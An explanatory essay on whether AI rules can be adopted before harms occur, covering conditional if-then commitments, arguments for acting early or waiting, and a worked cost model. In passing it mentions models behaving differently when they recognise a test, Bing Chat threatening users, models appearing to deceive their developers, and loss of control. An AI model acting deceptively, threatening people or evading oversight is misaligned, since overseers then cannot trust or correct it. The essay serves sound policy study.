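# The political feasibility of regulating AI before it becomes dangerous

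## What early regulation of AI means

Early regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means binding rules that a government adopts before the harm they address has occurred. Supporters argue that some harms from AI could be so large or come so fast that a government that waited for proof would get it too late to act. Those who would rather wait argue that governments can't write good rules for a danger nobody has seen. This choice between acting with too little evidence and waiting too long is called the evidence dilemma. Whether voters, officials and companies would accept early rules is a separate, political question.

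Much of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models, and new ones can often do things that earlier ones could not.

### Early, reactive and conditional rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) puts transparency and safety duties on the developers of frontier models. It is an early rule because the catastrophes it aims to prevent have not happened. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 is reactive regulation, because people were already spreading fake sexual images of real people when Congress required online platforms to remove such images when notified.

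*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts the available tools by whether they prevent harm or respond to it. Licences, tests before release and limits on what a model can do are mostly preventive, while incident reports and takedown duties are mostly responsive. Liability law does some of both, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it.

Legislators agree on a conditional rule now, but its obligations start only when a stated trigger occurs, such as a model reaching a measured capability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. In its worked example, the trigger is a model's ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial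 chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A company may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such coaching. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so well that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Developers of weaker models have little to do beyond testing for the capability.

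People who disagree about timing can support the same rule if it relies on preset thresholds. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that such thresholds fix who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when. However, abilities are hard to measure. A model that seems to lack an ability may show it once somebody prompts it better or gives it more tools, so the Carnegie Endowment's primer suggests a buffer, with safeguards starting when tests indicate that a model is near the threshold.

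Most commitments of this kind are voluntary so far. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), a paper by AI researchers, called on the major companies to lay them out promptly, to cover the period until regulations were complete. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these commitments had become a key part of the companies' published safety frameworks. But a company can rewrite its own framework, so a commitment becomes a conditional rule only when a government makes it binding.

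### Regulating use and regulating development

"Regulating AI" can mean two quite different things. One is regulating how people use AI, for example in a bank's lending model, a hospital's diagnostic tool or a police force's face recognition. The other is regulating the development of more capable models, that is, the research and the very large training runs that produce each new generation.

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that campaigners routinely fail to distinguish rules on the use of AI from rules on its development. The distinction matters, in Koonin's view, because rules on use are feasible and already under way, while rules on development face hard limits. The methods are public, the chips are on sale, anyone can copy a finished model in seconds, and from outside a training run looks like any other heavy computing job. On this view, no single country can decide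 what capabilities exist in the world.

That is probably too strong for chips. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the chip supply chain is concentrated enough to give governments chokepoints for export controls, although Chinese firms responded by training models with less computing power. Koonin also argues only against the hope of controlling AI development worldwide, and the same paper recommends that laboratories operating in the United States keep detailed records of capabilities and safety tests for a government body to inspect. That recommendation is close to a transparency law such as SB 53.

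Rules on development can apply at different stages. Many proposals call for tests before a company releases a model. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that this is too late for some dangers. Thieves could steal a dangerous model from the company before its release. Later modification could bring out abilities that the tests missed, and a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and behave differently during it. The think tank therefore wants governments to define some systems as too risky to build. This is politically very different from requiring tests, because a ban on training a model leaves the company with no product to sell, rather than a delayed one.

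### Before which capability?

Calls to regulate AI "before it becomes dangerous" assume that this point is still ahead and that everyone will recognize it. Since 2024, it has become harder to be sure that it is still ahead. In September 2024, the Carnegie Endowment's primer stated that even the most powerful models were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks in cyberattack or in chemical and biological weapons. During 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

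AI now has the capability to carry out cyberattacks. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2026 that a model named Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used the model to devise better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, though neither attack endangered systems in use. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these weaknesses to the US government and see no immediate threat to the public.

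A rule on AI and cyberattacks written in December 2026 therefore cannot come before the capability. It can still come before the capability spreads to many more people, or before somebody uses it to cause a disaster, and it would count as early relative to that disaster.

OpenAI's own risk threshold shows how much depends on who sets it. In 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI's framework allowed no further development of a model that still scored "critical" with safeguards in place. Axios's *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly, limiting its strongest cyber abilities at first to trusted testers. That may be a reasonable safeguard, but OpenAI chose both the threshold and the response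 to crossing it. A binding rule would have left it less discretion.

Among the capabilities AI systems do not yet have, many safety researchers worry most about those that could lead to loss of control, in which systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current systems are not capable enough for this, but evidence of the component abilities is growing, and systems sometimes use the limited ones they have. Here some governments have acted in advance, at least on paper. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) lists the European Union's AI Act, SB 53 and a Chinese governance framework as policies that already cover loss of control.

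It is harder to say whether a rule on biological weapons would be early. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay by advocates of an immediate halt to frontier development, says the best systems have already shown that they can enable more people to develop dangerous pathogens. If that is right, a rule adopted today would come before an AI-assisted pandemic but after AI first became able to help cause one. A demand for rules "in time" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which capability the rules should precede.

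### Four tests of political feasibility

Political feasibility is the chance that a measure reaches the agenda, is enacted, survives repeal or dilution, and is enforced. Political scientists have long treated some of these steps as separate hurdles. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of decades of work on why governments take up some problems and ignore others, finds that many issues reach the agenda but produce no policy. There is a further gap between what an adopted policy promises and what officials carry out. Survival should be assessed separately because legislators can undo or postpone laws they have passed. Colorado's legislators, for example, delayed the state's 2024 law on AI bias.

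A hypothetical bill, the Model Containment Act, would require any company that trains a frontier model to let a government laboratory test whether the model could evade human control, and to stop training if it could. The bill is meant to come before any model has that capability.

After a run of alarming news stories, the bill gets a committee hearing, so it reaches the agenda. It passes by a narrow vote after its sponsors drop the requirement to stop training but keep the requirement to test. Two years later, a new majority keeps the act but postpones its start and exempts all but the largest companies, which makes its survival doubtful. The laboratory never gets the money to hire testers, so nobody reads the forms that companies file. Supporters would have called early regulation feasible on the day the act was signed, but by the fourth year it protects nobody.

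The sponsors gave up the duty to stop, which made the bill easier to enact but left less to enforce. An estimate of feasibility is therefore meaningful only if it specifies how strict the rule is. Conditional rules may also be easy to enact, because their main burdens lie in the future, but they may be hard to keep in force once a model reaches the trigger and its developer has the most to lose.

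### Support, salience and elites

Support is which side a person takes on an issue, and salience is how much the issue weighs in their attention and vote. A voter may tell a pollster that she favours the Model Containment Act and then vote on rent and petrol prices. A legislator who knows this can ignore the poll without losing votes. Policies often have high support but low salience, which frustrates their advocates.

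Some kinds of public attention also affect legislators more than others. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress. Public attention to AI led legislators' attention in general, but only when the public was discussing the economic side of AI; discussion of its ethics had no such effect. The general call, a public demand that AI be regulated or slowed which leaves the details of the rules open, may therefore raise attention to AI but not to the danger that the people making it have in mind.

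Elites (legislators, officials, company leaders and experts) also differ from the public, because they know more about the subject, have more at stake, and can block a bill that most voters like. Technology companies are unusual among elites because they can influence every part of the process at once, by promoting some problems over others, offering their own products as the solution, lobbying, and paying for research. The public and elites may also have different rules in mind. Koonin argues that popular resistance to AI in the United States is overwhelmingly about its use in hiring, policing and the media, and about its energy consumption, and hardly at all about whether the country should build more capable models. Koonin offers no survey evidence for this, but surveys can test it.

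### Events, windows and a confusing word

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a sudden, visible event that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues stress in *During Disaster* (2021) that many disasters never have this effect and that nobody can tell beforehand which will. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress, but school shootings draw attention and seldom change the law.

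A warning shot is an AI-caused event, short of catastrophe, that greatly raises concern about larger AI risks. A law passed after one would be a reaction to the smaller harm but would still be early with respect to the larger one. That is why people who doubt that governments ever act in advance still place hopes in such a law.

A policy window is a period when a law can pass because attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts advising the state, applied the idea to AI and warned that such windows do not stay open indefinitely.

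In many American news stories about AI law, "preemption" means a federal law or order overriding state laws, not acting early. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported one such plan, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives. A presidential order of December 2025 had the same aim. The dispute continued in late November 2026, when the privacy group EPIC maintained that no president or agency could erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The phrase "early regulation" avoids this confusion when describing rules that come before a harm. The two subjects are still connected, because a federal override could end the early rules for frontier models that California and New York have passed.

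### What each kind of evidence can answer

Most kinds of evidence bear on only some of the four tests, and researchers gathered part of it without AI in mind.

- Theory can show under what conditions acting early beats waiting. It cannot show that anyone would vote for it.
- Election studies ask whether voters reward politicians who prevent a disaster, or only those who turn up afterwards with relief.
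- The history of other technologies can tell us whether governments have ever regulated ahead of a disaster, and what helped them do it.
- AI incidents show whether smaller harms have moved governments so far.
- Opinion surveys measure which rules people support and, when the questions are good, how much they care.
- Experiments on messages can establish whether hearing a particular argument changes anyone's mind.
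- Studies of officials, companies and campaign money reveal whether those with the power to pass or block a rule want it.
- The record of actual bills is the only evidence that runs from agenda to enforcement, though it is better at showing what happened than why.

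## Arguments for acting early and for waiting

The argument for early regulation rests on five claims:

1. AI could do severe harm that nobody can undo.
2. Dangerous capabilities may arrive faster than legislatures can make law.
3. Clear proof of the danger may come too late to act on.
4. An industry becomes harder to regulate as it grows.
5. Rules that legislators write early can still be good enough.

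The argument for acting early fails if AI can't do severe harm, or if early rules are bound to be bad. The claims about speed, late proof of harm and growing industries are separate reasons against waiting, and any one of them might be enough.

How early a rule can come also depends on the capability it covers. AI can already be used in cyberattacks, so the most a new rule on them can do is come before a disaster, whereas a rule on loss of control can still come before AI is able to escape human control.

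### Severe harm and precaution

If a bank's lending model treats applicants unfairly, a court can order compensation and the bank can replace the model, but nobody could undo a pandemic that terrorists had started with an AI model's help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to address the risks of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches highly skilled people at most non-physical tasks. The paper treats severe harms separately from other harms because decisions about how to prevent them can't wait until they have been observed.

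Environmental lawyers call this kind of reasoning the precautionary principle. When an activity could do serious and irreversible harm, governments should not delay preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the principle is part of general international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content and that scientists disagree about whether AI poses such a risk. Even if the duty exists, it leaves open which rule a government should adopt, since a reporting requirement and a ban on training could both count as precautions.

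In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the reasoning behind the case for acting early. They compare AI catastrophe with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected incomplete measurements, and further measurement settled whether the asteroid was on course to hit. Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger of an AI system disastrously pursuing goals its makers never intended is speculative in the same sense, because the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They argue that forecasters' probabilities are based on neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, and often differ by orders of magnitude. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the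 basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

The asteroid comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because astronomers had telescopes and nobody had a reason to stop them from looking. If measuring the asteroid's path had been likely to take until 2031, a 2% chance of impact would have been a good reason to start building something to deflect it.

### How fast capabilities and laws move

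Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build very powerful AI by 2030. They also think AI may come to automate AI research and produce better AI, which would speed up the research further. People would then have very little calendar time to notice a problem and react. Shah and colleagues also assume that progress is continuous, meaning that capabilities won't leap far ahead of inputs such as computing power and research effort. Such rapid progress is compatible with this assumption, since a long series of small steps can still take only a few months.

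Legislatures, however, can take years to pass a law. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024, according to Druzin and colleagues. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those dates.

Sudden gains in AI's abilities make it harder to decide when to regulate. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that a model's average error falls quite predictably as developers add data and computing power, but specific abilities can appear suddenly. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. Earlier models solved 2% of them, and OpenAI's o3 then solved over 25%.

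The usual reply is that AI capabilities don't affect the world until people put them to use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, because firms must build products around it and reorganise their work. That would give lawmakers time to deal with its effects on hiring, medicine or employment. But they concede in a sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), that attackers can cause harm without going through a slow process of adoption. The reply therefore works for harms from ordinary business use, but does little to answer concerns about cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are the focus of many proposals for early regulation.

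### Waiting for proof

Shah and colleagues accept the evidence dilemma and prepare for severe harms before the evidence is clear. Many politicians and researchers want the evidence first. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from frontier models, and wrote that the state's approach must be based on empirical evidence and science. The same year, seventeen researchers argued that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt rules that commit them heavily.

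Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding evidence of danger before regulating can stop that evidence from ever appearing. AI companies hold much of the information the public would need. After users found in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, Microsoft fixed the product but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to put such problems in writing, because a plaintiff could later use an engineer's worried email in court. If a government won't require disclosure until it has evidence of danger, and companies won't produce that evidence until they are required to, regulation may be delayed for a long time.

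Casper and colleagues propose to resolve the choice between acting early and waiting by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, much as a ban on an ingredient does for food, while process regulation governs how they go about it, as a nutrition label does. They argue that ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because process rules reduce that ignorance. They list fifteen process measures, including registering frontier models with the government, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the EU had adopted nearly all fifteen at least in part, and the United States had only a government institute to study AI. Koonin notes that transparency laws for frontier developers have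 since taken effect in California and New York.

One objection to process rules is that they burden developers. Casper and colleagues think the burden is light, because the leading companies have already promised to take the most expensive of the proposed measures. Another objection is that requiring disclosure will lead to stricter laws. They answer that this would happen only if the disclosures persuaded legislators, and that a democracy has little reason to protect itself from that information.

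Their paper is less convincing where it compares today's calls for evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' old demands for more research. It also points out that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to AI companies that their article did not list. These points show who gains from delay, but not that the evidence on AI is already good enough. An important difference between the cases is that smoking was already killing people while the industry asked for more research, whereas no AI catastrophe has happened.

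The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make gathering evidence a policy goal, and they too recommend reporting requirements and whistleblower protections.

People who accept the evidence dilemma still have to decide how far ahead to prepare. Google DeepMind gives priority to risks for which its researchers can foresee how the necessary capabilities would arise. It leaves for later the risk that a system's goals drift over time, and new kinds of risk from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Shah and colleagues justify this by assuming continuity, meaning that capabilities grow step by step, so researchers can plan for the next few steps and revise the plan as they go. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but if the assumption is wrong, researchers will have the least time to deal with the risks they deferred.

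### The dilemma of control

Collingridge (1980) described an older version of the evidence dilemma in *The social control of technology*, calling it the dilemma of control. Early on, people can change a technology but don't know enough about its bad effects to avoid them. By the time they know enough, the technology is so deeply built into economic and social life that changing it is slow and expensive.

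The second half of the dilemma is as much about politics as engineering. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes how people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and how those who have come to depend on it then obstruct attempts to control it. Koonin expects this to happen with AI. The people who would resist limits on development include oncologists, farmers, software developers and teachers, and Koonin thinks they are too numerous and vocal for any administration to hold out against them for long.

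Koonin takes this as a reason not to attempt such limits. It could equally be a reason to act early, since a worthwhile limit will be easier to pass before those people rely on what it would take away. Kolt and colleagues use an epidemic to illustrate the general point. Closing borders does the most good in the first days, when officials know least, and may do none once the disease is everywhere. The case for a strong measure can therefore weaken as officials gather better evidence.

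But laws also create groups with an interest in keeping them. A regulator has staff, and the companies it regulates have compliance departments and perhaps fewer competitors. Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to correct instead of trying to predict better. For AI, that is a reason to avoid both letting the technology become irreversible and passing a law that nobody can later change.

### Rules that come too soon

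Irreversible laws are a central worry for Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who has since moved to a think tank. In a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80–90% and called AI-assisted bioweapons a real threat. Ball still opposes ambitious early regulation because "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that later choices have to build on the first ones, even when those were poor. Ball adds that government in a democracy is more or less meant to react.

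On this view, an early law could go wrong in several ways. It might target rogue AI when the greater danger turns out to be a few enormously rich AI companies. It might set thresholds based on the computing power used in training, which would become outdated, when regulating the companies themselves would work better. It might create an agency that the industry then captures. Ball's own example is open models, whose weights anyone can download. If concentrated power proves to be the main problem, these models could be a counterweight, and a safety law that discouraged them would have helped to concentrate power. Ball admits that open models might also turn out to be a terrible idea, but argues that nobody knows yet.

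Narayanan and Kapoor give more everyday examples of rules that write the wrong categories into law. A law might declare all AI in insurance "high-risk", although one insurer uses it to decide claims and another to turn scanned letters into text. Or it might treat every decision as either fully automated or not. A firm that has a good way for people to supervise a system without approving each decision would then face the same burden as a firm with no supervision.

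These are good arguments against detailed early rules but weaker ones against modest rules, and Ball seems to agree. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later, after being impressed by what newer "reasoning" models could do. Ball says that only small steps are fine for now. Much of the public disagreement over whether to act early or wait is about how large the first step should be.

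Legislators can also write rules that are easier to revise. The EU's AI Act is hard to amend as a whole, but Kolt and colleagues note that it leaves many details to secondary legislation, technical standards and a code of practice. They looked at four major governance frameworks, and none specified what new information should lead to a change. Rules that officials can revise quickly are also easier for their successors to remove. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was about as easy to revise as a binding measure can be, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

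### Other countries and resilience

Someone can accept that AI is dangerous and still think early limits on its development are a mistake. Koonin makes this argument, starting with the difficulty of verifying compliance. Making nuclear weapons takes large plants and rare materials, which inspectors can look for. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can at least check whether a customer is asking for a dangerous sequence. Koonin finds nothing comparable for AI. Countries also often fail to keep promises that require sacrifice, as the history of climate agreements suggests, and a country that limits AI gives up military strength as well as income. Democracies would probably comply openly while authoritarian states could cheat in secret, and a rule that slows only the more careful countries could leave everyone less safe.

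This is a serious objection to any plan that depends on worldwide restraint, but a weaker one to rules that a government can enforce on companies. If a few firms in one country build the most capable models, that country can affect what exists at the frontier, at least until others catch up.

How long that takes is disputed, but Kapoor and Narayanan think it is a matter of months. They call attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands "nonproliferation", after nuclear policy, and argue that these rely on a single barrier, which is gone if someone steals a model's weights or finds a cheaper way to train one. They favor resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. When computer worms began to cause billions of dollars of damage, software makers paid people to report flaws, tested their code automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Governments didn't restrict access to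 the internet. The equivalents today would be AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, and, in biology, closer screening of DNA orders and tracking of dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker has used AI.

The two authors regard a government intervention as more extraordinary, and in need of a stronger justification, the more it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, burdens companies that didn't cause the harm themselves, and bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. An early rule on frontier models will usually have the first two features, but not the third if a legislature passes it in the ordinary way.

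Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have so far done little to build resilience. It requires money from legislatures and cooperation between many agencies, and the United States is not good at this. They also acknowledge that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 show how the two approaches can complement each other. The lasting remedy is to replace the weak algorithms everywhere, but until then it helps if few people know how to exploit them.

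Strengthening hospitals and power grids before an attack is also acting early. These critics mainly want to delay restrictions on developers.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how much the choice between acting early and waiting depends on whether a warning comes in time. It uses an imaginary law, the Model Containment Act, meant to be in place before any AI system can evade human control.

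The act costs society C in testing, delay and lost benefits. The risk is real with probability p, in which case it would do harm H. The act prevents a share e of that harm. If the government waits and the risk is real, a clear warning comes in time with probability q, and the government then passes the same act. If no warning comes in time, the full harm occurs.

A government that acts early always pays C and still suffers whatever harm the act fails to prevent, so its expected loss is C + p(1−e)H. A government that waits pays for the act only if the risk is real and the warning comes. Its expected loss is pq[C + (1−e)H] + p(1−q)H. Comparing the two, acting early is better when

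p·e·(1−q)·H > C·(1−pq).

The left side is the harm that only acting early would have prevented. The right side is the expected extra cost of acting early, since a government that waits incurs C only if the risk is real and a warning comes in time.

In this example, the numbers are invented, with C at 10, H at 1,000 and p at 5%. The table gives the expected loss from each policy, and a lower loss is better.

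| Share of harm prevented | Chance of timely warning | Acting early | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, early or late | 0.8 | 35 | 30.4 |
| 0.5, early or late | 0.5 | 35 | 37.75 |
| 0.3 if early, 0.5 if late | 0.8 | 45 | 30.4 |
| 0.3 if early, 0.5 if late | 0.5 | 45 | 37.75 |

If the act works equally well at either time, the two policies are equally good when q, the chance of a timely warning, is about 0.61, and waiting is better when q is higher. If the early version is clumsier and prevents only 30% of the harm, as Ball would expect, waiting is better in both cases. Acting early would then be better only if q were below about 0.2.

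The result is just as sensitive to p. With an equally good act, acting early becomes the better policy once p passes about 9% if q is 0.8, or about 4% if q is 0.5. Forecasters' estimates of p can differ by a factor of ten or more, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that such calculations can't settle policy. The model is still useful for finding out what two people disagree about.

It also helps explain the appeal of process rules. Suppose a reporting law imposes a loss of 2, prevents no harm directly, and raises the chance of a timely warning from 0.5 to 0.8. A government that passes this law and otherwise waits expects to lose 32.4, which is less than it would lose by passing the full act early or by doing nothing.

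The model leaves out a good deal:

- It treats q as the chance of a warning, but the government must also manage to pass the act afterwards. If it succeeds only half the time, a q of 0.8 is really 0.4, and the expected loss from waiting rises to 40.2. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to fear this.
- It doesn't let a government improve an early act. If a warning allowed officials to raise the share prevented from 0.3 to 0.5 at no extra cost, the loss from acting early would fall from 45 to 37 or 40, depending on q. Waiting would still win, by less.
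- The warning costs nothing and is never a false alarm. Real warnings may be disasters in their own right.
- Other countries don't appear. If they build the same systems without the act, e is smaller at any date.
- A 5% chance of losing 1,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 50. Somebody who thinks the harm is human extinction may well reject that.

### An economic model of slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) developed a much fuller model, in which society learns about a danger over time. Each of an economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage in each sector using it is proportional to the technology's capability by then, and some sectors can't switch back.

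A planner who cares about everyone's welfare will let a sector adopt the technology when the immediate gain in output is greater than the expected loss. That loss is the product of four things: the current probability that the technology is disastrous, the rate at which a disaster would occur if it is, the chance that the sector will be unable to stop using it, and the size of the lasting damage. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology is disastrous. The best policy is therefore to let a few low-risk sectors adopt it first and the others follow at an increasing pace.

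In their numerical example, the chance of disaster starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors can't switch back to the old technology, which improves by 2% a year. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance falls to about 8%. Full adoption of the new technology should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

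The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that a better technology should spread more slowly if its potential damages are large, with adoption "typically" slow at first and faster later. One reason is that the potential damage grows with the technology's abilities. The other is that when the future benefits are very large, a short delay loses only a small part of them, while a disaster could destroy them all.

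In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order if the uses most harmful to society are profitable. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems, but governments rarely have the information needed to set it. A simpler policy is to allow the technology in the less dangerous sectors and ban it in the others until a fixed date.

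This reverses the usual argument for delaying regulation, which is that we should learn more before we commit ourselves. In the model, society should hold back the technology while it learns, because adoption can't be reversed. If laws are also hard to reverse, as Ball believes, the choice depends on which is harder to undo, and the model doesn't include that comparison.

The model has other limits as support for early AI regulation. It covers the use of a technology across an economy, which Koonin agrees governments can regulate, but not the development of more capable models. It assumes a single planner, no foreign rivals, and learning that happens at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Its most doubtful idea for AI is that years without a disaster are reassuring. They are reassuring when a technology's chance of causing disaster stays the same from year to year, but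 if developers keep releasing more capable models, a safe decade with the old ones is weaker evidence about the next. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded, and that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings.

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two competing lines of research and finds that the best form of regulation depends heavily on how large the possible harm is relative to the benefits. Gans also considers rules that apply after harm occurs, especially liability. Liability is attractive because nobody needs to predict the harm. But it can be hard to prove what caused the harm, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

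### Conditional rules as a compromise

A conditional rule is meant to provide the benefits of acting early without most of the burden. In his Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments, Holden Karnofsky explains why people who disagree about timing can accept the same rule. Those who expect a dangerous capability very soon think the safeguards will start soon, and those who expect it late or never think the rule will require little more than running some tests.

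In the worked example, most of C is incurred only if the trigger is reached. The rule also makes it more likely that a warning will come early enough to act on. After an alarming test result, a legislature starting from nothing may need three years to act, whereas a regulator with a law already in force might need a few weeks.

All this depends on measuring the trigger correctly. For the ability to coach a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the primer describes an ideal experiment. Researchers would recruit people with a college education but no relevant expertise, give them perhaps $50,000 and six months, and let half of them use the AI model. The model would have reached the trigger if the people using it succeeded more than about 10% of the time, and clearly more often than the rest. Nobody can run this experiment because it would involve making and releasing real weapons.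 Researchers could instead have people work on a harmless substitute in a laboratory, but that is slow and expensive. Most tests in use when the primer appeared were simpler, such as sets of questions on biology and chemistry.

The simple tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the trigger, but one that passes may not be near it. The simple tests are therefore most useful while models are weak. Once models pass, the choice is between expensive experiments and guesswork. In a follow-up paper, Karnofsky (2024) returned to the choice of capabilities that could serve as triggers, which is harder for some dangers than for others.

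Under the voluntary commitments, the company that built a model and wants to sell it is generally also the one that tests whether it has reached a threshold, such as OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyberattack. The Carnegie Endowment primer says that in the long run the system needs qualified outside auditors and the force of law, and that regulation should be stricter than what developers would choose for themselves. Until those auditors exist, a conditional law might only require companies to evaluate their own models.

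Even an honest tester can find a dangerous ability too late, because new methods can add abilities to a model after the tests are over. Karnofsky accepts that no one will ever be able to completely rule out that a model has reached the trigger. People may also see the trigger reached and do nothing. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, asks what triggers a sensible person would have written in 2020. One candidate is an AI system that behaves deceptively or only pretends to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done this or come close, and that development went on. The exercise is flawed, since it is easy in hindsight to choose triggers that one knows have been met. But the danger it describes is real, because when a capability arrives gradually, each step seems small and people get used to it.

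Competition also strains these rules. The primer suggests that voluntary commitments could include an escape clause that frees a company from its promise if a rival that made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. Such a clause may be reasonable in a promise between competitors, but in a law it would be a very large loophole. A government that left it out would have to face Koonin's objection about other countries.

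Conditional rules are also better suited to a small number of distinct catastrophes that safeguards could prevent. When harm builds up through many small incidents, there may be no single capability to use as a trigger, and Karnofsky thinks it may be better to watch for incidents and respond to them.

In September 2024 the primer predicted that companies would experiment for a year or two and that regulation might be possible from about 2026. It considered it too early to require any specific commitment by law, so this compromise also involved waiting. AI capable of cyberattacks arrived before regulation did. If a conditional rule with a cyberattack trigger passed today, it could apply in full immediately, and its sponsors would have to win the same argument over costs as the sponsors of any ordinary law. The trigger for loss of control has probably not been reached, so legislators could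 agree to the safeguards before any company has a finished model to defend.

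## Whether general calls for regulation build awareness

Legislators are unlikely to agree on safeguards against a danger that few of their voters have heard of. Some campaigners therefore want to build awareness first, through general calls for regulation or a slowdown. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Few people have thought about severe risks from AI.
2. A general call is easy to join, so it can gather a broad and visible coalition.
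3. Once people see who has joined, the concern becomes respectable.
4. Specific bills and warning signs then meet an audience that can understand them.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published in May 2023, was mainly meant to make concern about AI respectable. The Center, a nonprofit, wanted to make it easier to voice the most severe concerns and to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher who privately fears a catastrophe may keep quiet because she thinks her colleagues would laugh. When she sees hundreds of their names on a statement, she learns that they share her fear, and they learn that everyone else now knows it too.

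Campaigners for a pause in AI development have developed their argument about warning signs in the most detail, in reply to allies who expect a small disaster to persuade the public. If an AI system running machines in intensive care units killed several thousand patients, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a bereaved family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest. On this view, an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly, and have some idea what to do next, so somebody has to teach them this beforehand.

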